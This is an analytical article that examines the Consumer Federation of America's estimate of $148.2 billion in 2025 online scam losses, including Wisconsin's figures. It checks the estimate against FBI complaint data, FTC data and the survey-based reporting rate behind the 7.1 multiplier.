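# The Consumer Federation of America's 2026 Estimate of Online Scam Losses, in Wisconsin and the United States

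## What the Consumer Federation of America reported in July 2026

The Consumer Federation of America (CFA) is an association of US consumer groups that studies consumer problems and campaigns for laws to address them. On July 28, 2026, in an update to *The Scam Economy* (2026), it estimated that Americans lost $148.2 billion to online scams and other internet crime during 2025, including about $1.4 billion in Wisconsin. An online scam here means any deception over the internet to obtain money, such as a fake investment site, a fake romance or a fake tech support call. Victims told the FBI they had lost $20.9 billion, and CFA multiplied that by 7.1 to account for people who never file a complaint.

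The next day, a news service reported the Wisconsin figures to local radio audiences under a headline linking them to the growth of artificial intelligence.

### Who CFA is, and what it wants

CFA was founded in 1968. According to CFA's *Our History*, Esther Peterson, then the White House's consumer adviser, had urged consumer groups to form a federation that would press for consumer legislation, and trade unions, credit unions and cooperatives helped to organise it. Nearly 200 non-profit groups now take part in the federation and govern it through a board of directors. In *About CFA*, the organisation lists both research and advocacy among its jobs and says that its research provides a basis for its policy positions.

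The two jobs are closely connected in CFA's work on scams. In April 2026 the Consumer Federation of America (2026) announced a class action in the District of Columbia against Meta, the owner of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, accusing it of misleading users about its efforts against scam advertisements while profiting from them. Meta denies this and says it will fight the case, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Consumer group sues Meta over alleged failure to curb scam ads*. CFA cited its loss estimate when it announced the suit. On September 30 it published a letter to Congress from the coalition United to Stop Online Scams, which asked members to hold technology companies accountable when their products facilitate fraud. CFA's *Coalition Sends Letter to Congress to Stop Growing Threat of Tech-Enabled Scams* opens with the $148 billion figure. On December 1 CFA led a group of organisations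 in submitting comments on impersonation scams on digital platforms to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer protection agency.

CFA has a stake in how large its estimate looks, which is a good reason to check the number but not to assume it is too high. Checking it is fairly easy because CFA published its formula, its inputs and several of the assumptions that a critic would want to challenge.

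### From $119 billion to $148.2 billion

The first version of the Consumer Federation of America's *The Scam Economy*, published on March 11, 2026, estimated losses of $119 billion for 2024, when victims had reported $16.6 billion to the FBI. CFA used the gap between the two figures to argue that online platforms should publish quarterly counts of the scams their users report, and should verify advertisers' identity and payment details before running their ads. CFA also wanted the FBI and the FTC to publish their own estimates of how much fraud goes unreported.

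After the FBI released its complaint figures for 2025, CFA ran the same calculation on them. The short July update adds newer census data and a loss per household, but no new evidence about how many victims report.

CFA's estimate therefore depends on complaints to the Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), which the FBI set up in May 2000 to take public reports of internet crime. According to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), the center received 1,008,597 complaints in 2025, or almost 3,000 a day. Its analysts review complaints "as appropriate", give each a single crime type, adjust the stated loss where they see cause, and remove duplicate losses as far as they can. IC3 also groups related complaints for police to investigate, and can alert banks quickly enough to freeze a payment. A *reported loss* is the amount complainants said they had lost, after any corrections by analysts.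 An *estimated loss* is CFA's scaled-up figure. CFA calls it the "true" cost, a confident term for a figure obtained by multiplying two numbers, one of them from a survey.

CFA divides the reported loss by 14%, the share of fraud victims who told the authorities in a 2017 survey by the Bureau of Justice Statistics, the Justice Department's statistical agency. This is nearly the same as multiplying by 7.1, and $20.877 billion times 7.1 is $148.2 billion. CFA also multiplies each state's reported loss by 7.1, since the survey gives no reporting rates by state, and it does the same for age groups and types of scam. The estimates therefore add no information about differences or trends beyond what is already in the complaints. A state that ranks 26th in reported losses also ranks 26th in estimated losses, and if reported losses go up by a quarter, so do estimated losses.

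This is in fact what happened between the two editions. CFA gives the national increase as 25.8%, or $30.3 billion, and 25.8% is simply the rise in losses reported to IC3. (Anyone who subtracts the published $119 billion from $148.2 billion will get $29.2 billion instead. CFA divided by 14% in March and multiplied by the rounded 7.1 in July, and the rounding accounts for the difference.)

### The national figures

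CFA gives two totals because IC3 also collects complaints about crimes other than scams. The larger, $148.2 billion, covers every kind of crime reported to IC3. The smaller, $125.6 billion, covers only what the FBI calls *cyber-enabled fraud*, in which criminals use the internet or other technology to commit fraud, often to steal money, data or identities. This is the official category closest to "online scams". It accounted for 452,868 complaints in 2025, a little under half of all complaints but about 85% of the losses.

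| | Reported to IC3, 2025 | CFA's estimate | Change from 2024, as CFA gives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scams and internet crime | $20.877 billion | $148.2 billion | +25.8% |
| Cyber-enabled fraud | $17.697 billion | $125.6 billion | +26% |
| Losses involving cryptocurrency | $11.4 billion | $80.7 billion | +21.9% |
| Investment scams | $8.6 billion | $61.4 billion | +31.6% |
| Victims aged 60 and over | $7.7 billion | $55.0 billion | +61% |
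| Victims under 20 | $67 million | $476 million | +198% |

The rows overlap heavily. If a retired teacher puts her savings into a fake cryptocurrency exchange and complains to IC3, her loss counts in five of the six rows. The $148.2 billion also includes the $6.3 billion that CFA estimates for AI-enabled fraud.

The 26% increase in cyber-enabled fraud shown in the last column looks wrong. In March, CFA put reported losses from this fraud at $13.7 billion for 2024, and a rise from there to $17.697 billion is 29%. CFA also wrote that fraud's share of all reported losses rose from 83% to almost 85%, which could only happen if fraud losses grew faster than the total.

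CFA also doesn't fully explain the $3.2 billion gap between the two reported totals. It describes the gap as data breaches, ransomware (software that locks a computer until the owner pays), other malware, botnets and SIM swaps, in which a criminal takes over a victim's phone number. But the FBI's figures for those five crime types add up to only about $520 million, so most of the gap must come from other types. Personal data breaches, at $1.3 billion, are probably the largest of them.

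CFA calculated its average loss of $1,009 per household from its table of states, which adds up to $134.0 billion, not from its national estimate of $148.2 billion. The table's total is lower because about $2 billion of the reported losses belong to no state in it. The heading of CFA's press release, *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026), gives the average alongside the $148 billion, as if one came from the other. Dividing $148.2 billion among the country's 132.7 million households would give more than $1,110 each.

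Most of that $2 billion came from abroad. The FBI attributes almost $1.6 billion of the 2025 losses to complainants in other countries, most often Canada, India and Japan. CFA wrote in March that its estimate was limited to crimes with victims in the United States, but the national total it multiplies includes losses from these complainants. Multiplied by 7.1, their losses make up about $11 billion of what "Americans lost". Of CFA's own figures, the $134.0 billion is the better one for losses inside the country, although it leaves out Puerto Rico, the smaller territories and complainants who named no state.

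In its March press release, *Americans Estimated to Lose $119 Billion Annually to Online Scams* (2026), the Consumer Federation of America said its estimate covered only direct losses to individuals. IC3's totals, however, include business email compromise, in which a criminal hijacks or imitates an email account to redirect a payment, usually a company's. Complainants reported losing $3.0 billion to it in 2025, more than to any other crime type except investment scams.

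### Wisconsin

CFA's table lists 16,680 complaints and $194,227,722 in reported losses for Wisconsin, both from FBI data. CFA multiplied the reported losses by 7.1 to get estimated losses of $1,379,016,826. It then divided that estimate by the state's population of 5,972,787 and by its 2,535,198 households to get $230 per person and $543 per household. Without the multiplier, Wisconsin's reported losses come to about $33 per person and $77 per household.

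Wisconsin did better than most states by either measure. CFA's averages for the whole table are $392 per person and $1,009 per household, so the average Wisconsin household lost a little over half the national figure. The FBI ranks Wisconsin 19th in complaints per resident but 45th in losses per resident, in a list of 52 that includes the District of Columbia and Puerto Rico. Losses per resident were low because the average complaint involved less money, about $11,600 in Wisconsin compared with $20,699 nationally.

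The average of $543 per household is also not a typical household's loss. On CFA's own assumptions, most households lost nothing and a small number lost a great deal. If the number of cases, like the dollar losses, was 7.1 times what was reported, Wisconsin would have had about 118,000 cases. That is fewer than one for every twenty households, and some of those cases would involve companies or no loss at all.

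For 2024, CFA had listed $169,942,495 in reported losses for Wisconsin, an estimate of $1.2 billion and a loss of $204 per person.

### The news story of July 29

Most people in Wisconsin who heard of the estimate probably did so through Public News Service's *Consumer report* (2026), a short piece by Judith Ruiz-Branch for the service's Wisconsin branch, headlined "Consumer report: Wisconsin scam losses soar amid AI growth". Local stations picked it up. A station in Hancock, Michigan, posted it the same day, and on August 4 the Wisconsin public radio station WXPR posted a story by Burton (2026), *Consumer report*, under the same headline.

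Ruiz-Branch reported that Wisconsin residents had lost an estimated $1.4 billion, "a spike of nearly 15%" from the year before, and that the average household had lost more than $500. CFA's update contains no growth rate for any single state, so the percentage must come from comparing the two editions. Reported losses in Wisconsin rose by 14.3%. The "nearly 15%" most likely comes from comparing the new estimate of $1.379 billion with the rounded $1.2 billion from March, which gives 14.9%. Although a headline used the word "soar" for Wisconsin's increase, it was well below the national increase of 25.8%.

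"Amid AI growth" appears only in the article's headline. The article gives no figure for scams that involve AI, and CFA's update has one sentence on the subject, with only national numbers. "Amid" doesn't strictly claim a cause, although most readers will take it that way. The article's material on AI comes from an interview with Ben Winters, CFA's director of AI and privacy, who also wrote the forewords to both editions.

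Winters told Public News Service that scammers face too little enforcement, while tools that make their work easier stay on the market. He said the lack of rules on AI helps them a great deal. He also blamed the Trump administration, arguing that federal officials had been making progress against scammers before deep cuts to funding and staff at the consumer and financial protection agencies contributed to the sharp increase in losses. (The story links here to a statement about the budget of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which supervises banks and lenders on behalf of their customers.) He warned that AI-generated content is getting harder to detect, so the common tips for spotting a scam are out of date. He instead advised people to pause whenever someone wants money quickly, and to hang up or wait before answering.

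Winters offered no numbers in the story for these causal claims about AI and the agencies. He made the point about AI more strongly in his March foreword, where he wrote that AI was "supercharging" scams. His July foreword is about social media platforms and does not mention AI's part in scams.

A listener in Wisconsin would have come away believing three claims. The first is that people lose about seven times as much as they report, so the state's real loss for 2025 was nearer $1.4 billion than $194 million. The second is that losses are growing fast, by nearly 15% in Wisconsin and by a quarter nationally, because more money is going to scammers and not just because more victims are filing complaints. The third is that AI is helping to drive the increase. CFA's multiplication is relevant only to the first claim, and each claim could be true or false regardless of the other two.

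## Complaint records: what victims told the FBI and other agencies

CFA's estimate multiplies any error in IC3's complaint records by seven. The FBI publishes enough detail to check many of the figures. The 2025 records support a high minimum for losses and show fairly clearly which scams cost people the most, but they are much weaker evidence of how fast losses are growing, especially in a single state.

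### How a complaint becomes a statistic

Anyone who believes an internet crime has affected them can fill in a form on IC3's website, from any country, for themselves or for someone else. According to the FBI's *Frequently Asked Questions*, IC3 asks for the victim's contact details, the date, amount and recipient of each payment, the total loss, anything known about the criminal, and an account of what happened. IC3 doesn't collect evidence or accept attachments, but it tells people to keep their receipts and chat transcripts in case another agency wants them. Its analysts review complaints without investigating them, then pass them to agencies that decide whether to act. Before filing, complainants must accept a warning that false information can lead to a fine or prison.

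Nobody can cancel a complaint, and a victim with new information has to file another one, so the number of complaints is not a count of victims.

The FBI calls its dollar figures *adjusted losses* because analysts can correct the amounts that complainants enter. It gives no formula for the correction and warns that a figure can change as a case develops. For ransomware, it normally leaves out lost business, wages and repairs, so a factory that stands idle for a week but pays no ransom might add nothing to the total. Some companies also report no loss.

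The total could also be too high for other reasons. IC3 received 10,516 complaints about recovery scams, in which criminals offer to get back money a victim has already lost. Losses came to $1.4 billion, but the FBI notes that they may include money from the earlier scam. If a victim complained about the first scam in 2024 and the second in 2025, the same savings could count in both years. Fake investment sites also show customers invented profits, which some victims may report as losses. Banks froze $679 million in 2025 after IC3 alerted them, and the FBI doesn't say in its data notes whether it deducts such money.

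Even if all the recovery-scam losses and frozen money were subtracted, about $18.8 billion would remain. That figure excludes losses by people who never complained, so the reported total serves as a rough minimum.

Analysts don't classify every complaint. The FBI's list of crime types adds up to 768,452 complaints, about 240,000 short of the total. The gap has little effect on the loss figures, because the same list covers all but about $580 million of the losses.

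### Where the money went

Most of the roughly one million complaints IC3 received in 2025 probably involved no loss. In 2024, only 256,256 of 859,532 complaints (30%) involved a loss, according to the FBI's *2024 IC3 Annual Report*. The FBI's average loss of $19,372 for that year includes people who lost nothing; those who lost money lost about $65,000 on average. By contrast, the 59,271 people who complained about fake road toll demands in 2024 lost a total of $129,624, or about $2 each.

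The table shows the six costliest crime types of 2025, followed by the two that drew the most complaints.

| Crime type | Complaints, 2025 | Reported loss | Loss per complaint | Change in losses from 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment scams | 72,984 | $8.65 billion | $118,500 | +32% |
| Business email compromise | 24,768 | $3.05 billion | $123,000 | +10% |
| Tech support scams | 47,794 | $2.13 billion | $44,700 | +46% |
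| Personal data breaches | 67,456 | $1.31 billion | $19,500 | −10% |
| Romance and confidence scams | 23,159 | $929 million | $40,100 | +38% |
| Government impersonation | 32,424 | $798 million | $24,600 | +97% |
| Phishing (messages posing as a real company's) | 191,561 | $216 million | $1,100 | +208% |
| Extortion | 89,129 | $122 million | $1,400 | −14% |

Investment scams made up 7% of complaints and 41% of losses, while phishing made up 19% of complaints and 1% of losses. The number of complaints about a type of scam is therefore a poor guide to how much money its victims lose. These differences are too large to be the result of a few misfiled cases.

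Growth rates for single crime types deserve more caution. Phishing losses went from $160 million in 2022 to $19 million in 2023, $70 million in 2024 and $216 million in 2025, while phishing complaints fell every year. Investment losses rose much more steadily, from $3.3 billion to $4.6 billion, $6.6 billion and $8.6 billion over the same years. The investment figures are better evidence of a real increase, though they too depend on how many victims report their losses.

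Complaints that mention cryptocurrency accounted for $11.4 billion, or 54% of the losses. IC3 adds a cryptocurrency label, separate from the crime type, to any complaint that refers to virtual currency. It has a similar label for AI. The figure therefore includes the whole loss in a complaint, even if the victim paid only part of it in cryptocurrency. These losses grew by 22% in 2025, while all other losses grew by about 30%.

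### Victims over 60, and three different growth rates

The average loss per complaint rises with each age group, from about $2,100 for people under 20 to $38,500 for people 60 and over. The oldest group filed 201,266 complaints and reported losing $7.749 billion. Of these complainants, 12,444 lost more than $100,000, compared with about 7,500 the year before.

CFA put the increase in this age group's losses at 61%. The correct figure is the FBI's 59%, which is based on a 2024 total of $4.885 billion. One chart in the 2024 report rounds that total down to $4.8 billion, and calculating the increase from the lower number gives CFA's 61%. The FBI also prints 37% beside this age group, but that is the rise in complaints, from 147,127 to 201,266.

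Even 59% is probably too high. Complainants don't have to give their age, and the share who left it out fell from 37% in 2024 to 22% in 2025, so every age group gained complaints that would have had no age attached a year earlier. If the people who gave no age had the same mix of ages and losses as those who did, losses among those over 60 rose by roughly 40%, still well above the rise in losses overall.

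CFA's figures for young people are less reliable. It reported that losses among victims under 20 rose 198% from the $22.5 million in the FBI's age chart for 2024. But another table in the same FBI report breaks that group's losses down by crime type, and those amounts add up to about $41 million, which would make the increase 65%. For people in their twenties, the crime-type total for 2024 is lower than the one in the age chart, and using it changes the increase from 4% to 62%. The two tables match for 2025, so the problem is in the 2024 baseline.

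Seventy-three complaints of business email compromise account for $15.1 million of the $67.1 million lost by people under 20. Few teenagers control company payments on that scale, so some of these complainants may have entered the wrong age.

Among people over 60, the average loss per complaint to the FBI rose from about $33,200 in 2024 to $38,500 in 2025. The FBI's published averages, $83,000 for 2024 and $38,500 for 2025, aren't directly comparable because the 2025 figure divides the losses by all complaints, while the 2024 figure apparently counts only complaints with a loss.

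### Wisconsin and its neighbours

Reported losses in Wisconsin rose 14.3% in 2025, which Public News Service gave as "nearly 15%", from the $169.9 million that the FBI lists for 2024. In March, UpNorthNews' *Wisconsinites are losing a lot more money to online scams* (2026) put the state's reported losses for 2024 at more than $247 million, a figure the FBI's state table doesn't support. Measured from that figure, losses would have fallen by about a fifth in 2025.

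| | Reported loss, 2024 | Reported loss, 2025 | Change in losses | Change in complaints | Loss per resident, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wisconsin | $169.9 million | $194.2 million | +14% | +73% | $33 |
| Illinois | $479.1 million | $535.3 million | +12% | +30% | $42 |
| Iowa | $72.9 million | $95.5 million | +31% | −24% | $29 |
| Michigan | $241.7 million | $381.1 million | +58% | +36% | $38 |
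| Minnesota | $203.4 million | $248.9 million | +22% | +47% | $43 |
| 50 states and the District of Columbia | $13.56 billion | $18.87 billion | +39% | +32% | $55 |

Illinois was the only neighbouring state where losses grew more slowly than in Wisconsin. Losses also grew more slowly in Nevada, New Hampshire and New Mexico, and they fell in Wyoming and the District of Columbia. Every other state had a larger increase than Wisconsin.

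The 39% rise in the last row of the table is higher than the usual national figure of 25.8%, which covers everything IC3 received, including complaints from abroad and from people who named no state. (The 25.8% is also calculated from a rounded 2024 total of $16.6 billion. The FBI's own average implies a total of $16.65 billion and a rise of 25.4%.) Losses outside the 50 states and the District fell from about $3.1 billion to $2.0 billion, so losses inside them grew faster than the total. Complaints from the United Kingdom alone dropped from 102,692 to 4,106. Some of the 39% may also come from more Americans filling in their state, just as more of them filled in their age. The true growth in losses inside the country is therefore very uncertain, but 39% is the fairer figure for comparing Wisconsin with other states.

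Complaints from Wisconsin rose from 9,619 to 16,680, while the average loss per complaint fell from about $17,700 to $11,600. The state moved from 33rd to 19th in complaints per resident and from 31st to 45th in losses per resident, although its total losses rose. (Its rank of 45th is the same with or without Puerto Rico, which comes last.) More people may have reported small losses or attempted scams, or scammers may have reached more people in Wisconsin but taken less from each. The complaint totals aren't enough to tell which explanation is right. In Iowa, complaints fell by a quarter while losses rose by almost a third, so the two measures don't always move together.

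All of Wisconsin's increase came from people over 60, whose reported losses rose from $50.5 million in 2024 to $92.0 million in 2025. Reported losses for everyone else fell from $119.4 million to $102.2 million. Part of this shift must be due to more complainants giving their age.

### How a few large thefts can move a state

In 2024 the District of Columbia had by far the highest reported losses per resident. In March the Consumer Federation of America listed it as the hardest-hit place in the country, with estimated losses of $2,965 per person. Its reported losses fell by two-thirds in 2025, from $291.5 million to $97.4 million.

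The reason is that District residents over 60 reported $251.5 million in losses to the FBI in 2024, 86% of the District's total, in just 267 complaints. In 2025 the same age group filed 382 complaints but reported only $10.1 million in losses. Cryptocurrency was involved in $262.6 million of the District's 2024 losses, so the most likely explanation is one or a few very large cryptocurrency thefts. CFA multiplied those losses by about seven, as it did the rest, which in effect assumes that several other thefts of that size went unreported.

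In West Virginia, by contrast, losses rose from $24.2 million to $92.6 million, while complaints rose by 62%. Losses involving cryptocurrency account for only $15.5 million of that increase, and losses of people over 60 for only $13.2 million. Most of the rest may have come from a few large payments by companies or public bodies, although the tables don't identify them.

In April 2025, a city government office in Oregon sent more than $6 million to criminals after a business email compromise, and its bank then tried to recall the money. Four such cases would have been enough to produce Wisconsin's whole increase for the year, which was $24.3 million. The national total is much steadier. The District's $251.5 million was 86% of its own losses for 2024 but only 1.5% of the country's.

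The state tables also contain plain errors. The FBI lists $545.9 million in cryptocurrency losses for Oregon in 2025, but only $193.2 million in losses of all kinds.

### The Federal Trade Commission's figures

The FTC keeps a separate, broader record called the Consumer Sentinel Network. According to the FTC, this database collects reports directly from consumers and from police, state agencies, the Better Business Bureau, companies and non-profit groups. Unlike IC3, it includes scams that don't involve the internet. Reported losses were $15.9 billion in 2025, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Americans lost a record $15.9 billion to scams in 2025, FTC says*, up 27% from $12.5 billion in 2024.

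That is close to the rise in the FBI's total, but the two are not independent. The FTC's data overlap with the FBI's, as AARP, an advocacy group for older Americans, points out. A victim who files with both agencies raises both totals, so adding $15.9 billion to $20.9 billion would count some losses twice.

The FTC also added 70 data sources during 2025, according to its *Consumer Sentinel Network News* (2026). The Spokesman-Review put the number of sources at nearly 180, so a large share of them may have been new. Extra sources can raise the FTC's total without any increase in fraud. An FTC official quoted in the same article gave another reason for the jump, a sharp increase in people reporting losses of $100,000 or more. The FBI's figures for victims over 60 show the same pattern, which makes it more likely that large losses became more common, or at least that more of the people who suffered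 them came forward.

The FTC first counted 30,387 fraud reports from Wisconsin for 2024, with $106 million in losses and a median loss of $357, according to WICPA's *FTC report* (2025), a news item from the state's accountants' institute. The Wisconsin Department of Justice later reported losses of more than $109 million, presumably because the FTC's database had kept growing. The FTC had about three times as many reports from Wisconsin as IC3 did that year but less than two-thirds of the losses, and most of its reports were about much smaller losses.

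WICPA's *Wisconsinites experience fraud losses of $107M* (2025) reported that the state's losses had passed $107 million by the end of September 2025, including $32.8 million in the third quarter. Another quarter like that would bring the year's total to about $140 million, which is 28% more than in 2024 and twice the growth rate in the FBI's figures. Some of the difference in growth could come from the FTC's new data sources.

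### Wisconsin's own consumer agency

Wisconsin's Department of Agriculture, Trade and Consumer Protection (DATCP) takes complaints about everything from rent deposits to car repairs. It received 11,374 written complaints in 2024, according to The Farm's *Top 10 Complaints DATCP Received In 2024*, and more in 2025, Seehafer News reported. Disputes between landlords and tenants were the most common, with 2,620 complaints.

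Scams appear mostly in two complaint categories, and both declined. Telemarketing complaints, which include phishing and impersonation scams as well as unwanted sales calls, fell by 230 (15%) to 1,283. Identity theft complaints fell by 150 (24%) to 468. In the same year, complaints from Wisconsin to IC3 rose by 73%.

DATCP's numbers don't prove that scams declined. They are small, the categories are mixed, and someone who has lost money to a foreign cryptocurrency site may see little point in telling an agency that also handles complaints about landlords. The same caution applies to IC3's increase, because when people change where they report, one agency's count can rise and another's can fall with no change in the number of scams.

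Official advice can make victims more likely to report. Police often direct victims to IC3, according to an FBI leaflet, and the FBI urges people to file whatever the amount, partly because a quick complaint can help a bank freeze the money. If more police officers in Wisconsin gave that advice in 2025, complaints would have risen even if fraud had not. None of the agencies publishes a measure of how willing victims are to report, so it's impossible to tell how much of a change in complaints comes from a change in fraud and how much from a change in reporting.

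Complaints can't show how common scams are, because not every victim files one. Some tell only their bank. According to WICPA, bankers in Wisconsin say many customers realise within 24 hours that they have been scammed and come back hoping to reverse the payment. Others don't report the scam because they still believe the scheme is real. In 2025 the FBI used complaint data to find and warn 3,780 victims of cryptocurrency investment fraud, 78% of whom did not know they were being scammed.

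## From reported to estimated losses: the 7.1 multiplier

The Consumer Federation of America divides reported losses by a reporting rate of 14%, which is the same as multiplying them by about 7.1. This works if 14% of the money people lose appears in IC3's records. But the 14% is the share of victims who told the police. Using the share of money lost instead of the share of victims would make the estimate smaller, and using reports to IC3 instead of reports to the police would probably make it larger.

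### The survey behind the 14%

CFA took the 14% from Morgan's *Financial Fraud in the United States, 2017* (2021), a bulletin of the Bureau of Justice Statistics (BJS). The Census Bureau interviews a large sample of households for BJS about crimes they have suffered, including unreported ones. From October to December 2017, the interviews included questions about fraud for the first time, and about 51,200 adults answered them in person or by phone.

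The questions covered seven kinds of fraud: fake prizes and grants, debts that didn't exist, bogus charities, fake jobs, investment fraud, products or services that never came or turned out to be a scam, and fake romances or family ties. They included offline scams but excluded frauds against businesses. Respondents counted as victims only if they had lost money and hadn't got all of it back. Morgan estimated that 3.0 million adults, or 1.25%, had been victims by this definition in the previous 12 months. Of these victims, 14.0% had told the police, 77% had told family or friends, and 31% had contacted their bank or another payment provider.

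About two-thirds of the victims had paid for a product or service that never arrived or was a scam. Their median loss was $100, and only 10% of them went to the police. The 14% figure therefore mostly reflects how people react to fairly small losses.

The rate also has a standard error of 1.64 percentage points, so the true rate in 2017 could easily have been anywhere from 10.8% to 17.2%. Dividing the 2025 reported loss of $20.877 billion by those two rates gives $194 billion and $121 billion, respectively. This range doesn't account for any other doubts about the method.

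A bigger worry is whether the interviewers found the right victims. BJS had expected about 12% of adults to report a fraud, ten times what it found, and asked RTI International, a research institute, to investigate the difference. *Assessing the Quality of the National Crime Victimization Survey* (Langton, Krebs and colleagues, 2023) compared the results with 14 other sources of fraud data but couldn't determine the cause. Other surveys may have counted too much as fraud. In early test interviews for the BJS survey, people mentioned fast food that didn't look like its picture, so the team rewrote the questions to exclude such cases. But the new questions may have been too narrow, or people may have held back because the interview was about crime.

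The statistician Lohr, in *Fighting Fraud with Statistics*, called the survey a tremendous resource but noted that it may miss victims who don't know they were defrauded or won't tell an interviewer. Such people probably didn't tell the police either, so if there are many of them, the real share of victims who report is below 14%.

### Victims and dollars

Even if the 14% is exactly right, CFA's calculation works only if victims who don't report lose as much, on average, as victims who do. In the survey, Morgan found that victims who told the police had lost $3,440 on average, compared with $700 for those who hadn't.

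If seven victims fit these averages, one loses $3,440 and tells the police, and the other six lose $700 each and don't. The police know about $3,440 out of a true total of $7,640, so the right multiplier is 2.2. Multiplying the $3,440 by seven, as in CFA's method, gives about $24,000, more than three times the true total.

The survey's totals lead to the same result. Victims who told the police lost $1.457 billion of the $3.250 billion that all victims lost. The *dollar reporting rate*, the share of all losses borne by victims who report, was about 45%, which gives a multiplier of 2.23. With that multiplier, the national loss for 2025 comes to $46.6 billion instead of $148.2 billion.

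| Kind of fraud | Share of victims who told the police | Their share of the money lost | Multiplier for dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faked relationships | 37% | 71% | 1.4 |
| Debts that didn't exist | 31% | 34% | 3.0 |
| Prizes and grants | 17% | 44% | 2.3 |
| Employment | 13% | 23% | 4.4 |
| Products and services | 10% | 41% | 2.5 |
| Charity | 9% | 13% | 8.0 |
| All seven kinds | 14% | 45% | 2.2 |

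Investment fraud has no row because Morgan had too few cases. The employment and charity rows are also based on very few cases, but in every row the share of money is higher than the share of victims.

In its March report, CFA suggested that embarrassment keeps romance scam victims particularly quiet, and in July it multiplied their reported losses of $929 million by 7.1 to get $6.6 billion. In the survey, however, victims of faked relationships were the most likely of all victims to go to the police, and those who did had lost 71% of the money lost by this group. Dividing the reported losses by that share gives a total of $1.3 billion.

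Sampling error is large here too, because a few big losses can change the totals a lot. If the errors in the two sums are independent, the dollar reporting rate could range from about 27% to 62%. Those rates correspond to multipliers of 3.7 and 1.6, both well below 7.1.

In its March report, CFA acknowledges that people with larger losses may be more likely to report them, so the reporting rate for dollars could differ from the rate for victims. It adds that no established national estimate reliably measures the difference, which is defensible given the margins of error. But the bulletin that supplied the 14% also has a table dividing the money lost between victims who reported and those who didn't, which CFA doesn't mention when it discusses the problem. The same survey could support a national loss of $47 billion using the rate for dollars or $148 billion using the rate for victims.

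The FBI's own figures are another reason to doubt the multiplier. Complainants who lost money in 2024 lost about $65,000 on average. CFA's multiplier implies that for each of them, about six more people lost the same average amount and never told IC3. That average is hard to believe for people who didn't complain, because people with small losses have less reason to, although some people certainly do lose $65,000 without reporting it.

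### Why 2.2 could be too low

Replacing 7.1 with 2.2 would also be a mistake, because telling the police isn't the same as filing with IC3. Morgan found that 10.2% of victims had told a federal consumer agency, a category in which BJS included IC3. Langton and colleagues put the share for IC3 alone at 1.9%. CFA multiplies IC3's figures, and if it had used the IC3 rate, its multiplier would have been 53 and its estimate of national losses $1.1 trillion, or more than $8,000 per household.

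That result is absurd, and the reason is again the difference between victims and dollars. A multiplier for dollars needs two pieces of information:

dollar multiplier = 1 + (silent victims per reporting victim) × (average silent loss ÷ average reported loss)

At a reporting rate of 14%, about six victims don't report for every one who does. The multiplier is 7.1 if both groups lose the same amount on average, but about 2.2 if those who don't report lose a fifth as much, as they did in the survey.

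If 1.9% of victims complain, about 52 stay silent for each one who does. The multiplier is then about 11 if silent victims lose a fifth as much as complainants, 6 if they lose a tenth as much, and 2 if they lose a fiftieth as much. Even a fiftieth is possible, since the average loss in the 2017 survey was $1,090, about a sixtieth of the $65,000 average among IC3 complainants who reported losses in 2024, although the figures are seven years apart. None of the sources CFA cites measures how silent victims' losses compare with those of IC3 complainants.

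The 1.9% is uncertain. It implies that about 58,000 victims filed with IC3, but IC3 logged about 231,000 complaints about comparable frauds in 2017. Langton and colleagues listed possible reasons, including repeat complaints and complaints about attempts in which nobody lost money. Such attempts could explain most of the gap. Only 30% of IC3's complaints in 2024 involved a loss, and the same share of the 2017 complaints would be about 69,000.

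The survey is also a poor guide to the scams that now cost people the most. Investment scams accounted for 41% of the losses reported to IC3 in 2025, but only about 1% of victims and 2% of the money in the survey, and Morgan's estimate came from ten or fewer cases. Because the survey didn't cover businesses, it gives no reporting rate for business email compromise, which cost complainants another $3.0 billion in 2025.

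Better data on these scams could raise or lower the multiplier. A company that has wired $1 million to a criminal may report it at once so that its bank can try to recall the payment, or it may not report it, to protect its reputation. Investors may not report their losses because they still believe the scheme is real, as did most of the cryptocurrency investment victims whom the FBI warned in 2025.

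BJS also capped the largest loss amounts to protect respondents' privacy, so the survey's totals are too low. Victims who told the police tended to lose more, so the cap probably removed more from their total than from the total for victims who didn't. That would make the true dollar reporting rate somewhat higher than 45%, at least for reports to the police.

The right multiplier for IC3's dollar losses could therefore be 2, 7 or more than 10, and the survey can't narrow it down much further.

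### The other rates that CFA cites

CFA says it chose the BJS figure mainly because the survey was large and nationally representative and because IC3, like the police, is part of law enforcement. CFA calls its estimate a floor because several other sources give reporting rates below 14%.

One of those sources is the Global Anti-Scam Alliance, which surveyed 2,500 American adults in 2025. About 10% of the victims said they had gone to law enforcement. Another 9% to 12% had told a consumer protection authority or a national reporting site, which arguably describes IC3 better than "law enforcement" does.

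The economist Keith Anderson combined three FTC-sponsored surveys and found that 2.6% of victims had complained to a government agency. Most of the victims surveyed had lost very little, so it's no surprise that few complained. In the 2017 survey, the median loss was $100, and three-quarters of those who gave an amount had lost $250 or less.

CFA also quotes Donna Gregory, then the head of IC3, who told *The New York Times* in 2018 that the complaints IC3 received represented 10% to 12% of victims. This is the only rate on CFA's list that concerns IC3 itself, but CFA does not describe how she arrived at it.

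Other rates on the list are higher than 14%. In an April 2025 Pew Research Center poll, 26% of adults who had lost money to an online scam or attack said they had contacted law enforcement. CFA warns that this may overstate reporting because it covers only people with a direct financial loss, but CFA is trying to count those people's losses, and the BJS survey was also limited to them. Pew's figure is also more than seven years newer and specific to online crime, so it matches IC3's complaints at least as well. In July, CFA nevertheless described the 2017 survey as the most recent nationally representative measure of fraud reporting.

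CFA's March report also includes a survey by IPX1031, a property exchange company, in which 43% of people said they reported scam attempts to the relevant authorities. CFA thinks many of them meant their bank or a company's customer service. The official crime survey for England and Wales found that victims reported about 15% of frauds to the police or to Action Fraud, the national reporting centre.

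The table applies each rate to the 2025 total in the way that CFA applied its 14%.

| Source | Reporting rate | Multiplier | National loss, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPX1031 | 43% | 2.3 | $49 billion |
| Pew | 26% | 3.8 | $80 billion |
| England and Wales | 15% | 6.7 | $139 billion |
| BJS (CFA's choice) | 14% | 7.1 | $148 billion |
| Head of IC3 | 10–12% | 8.3–10 | $174–209 billion |
| Global Anti-Scam Alliance | about 10% | 10 | $209 billion |
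| Anderson | 2.6% | 38 | $803 billion |

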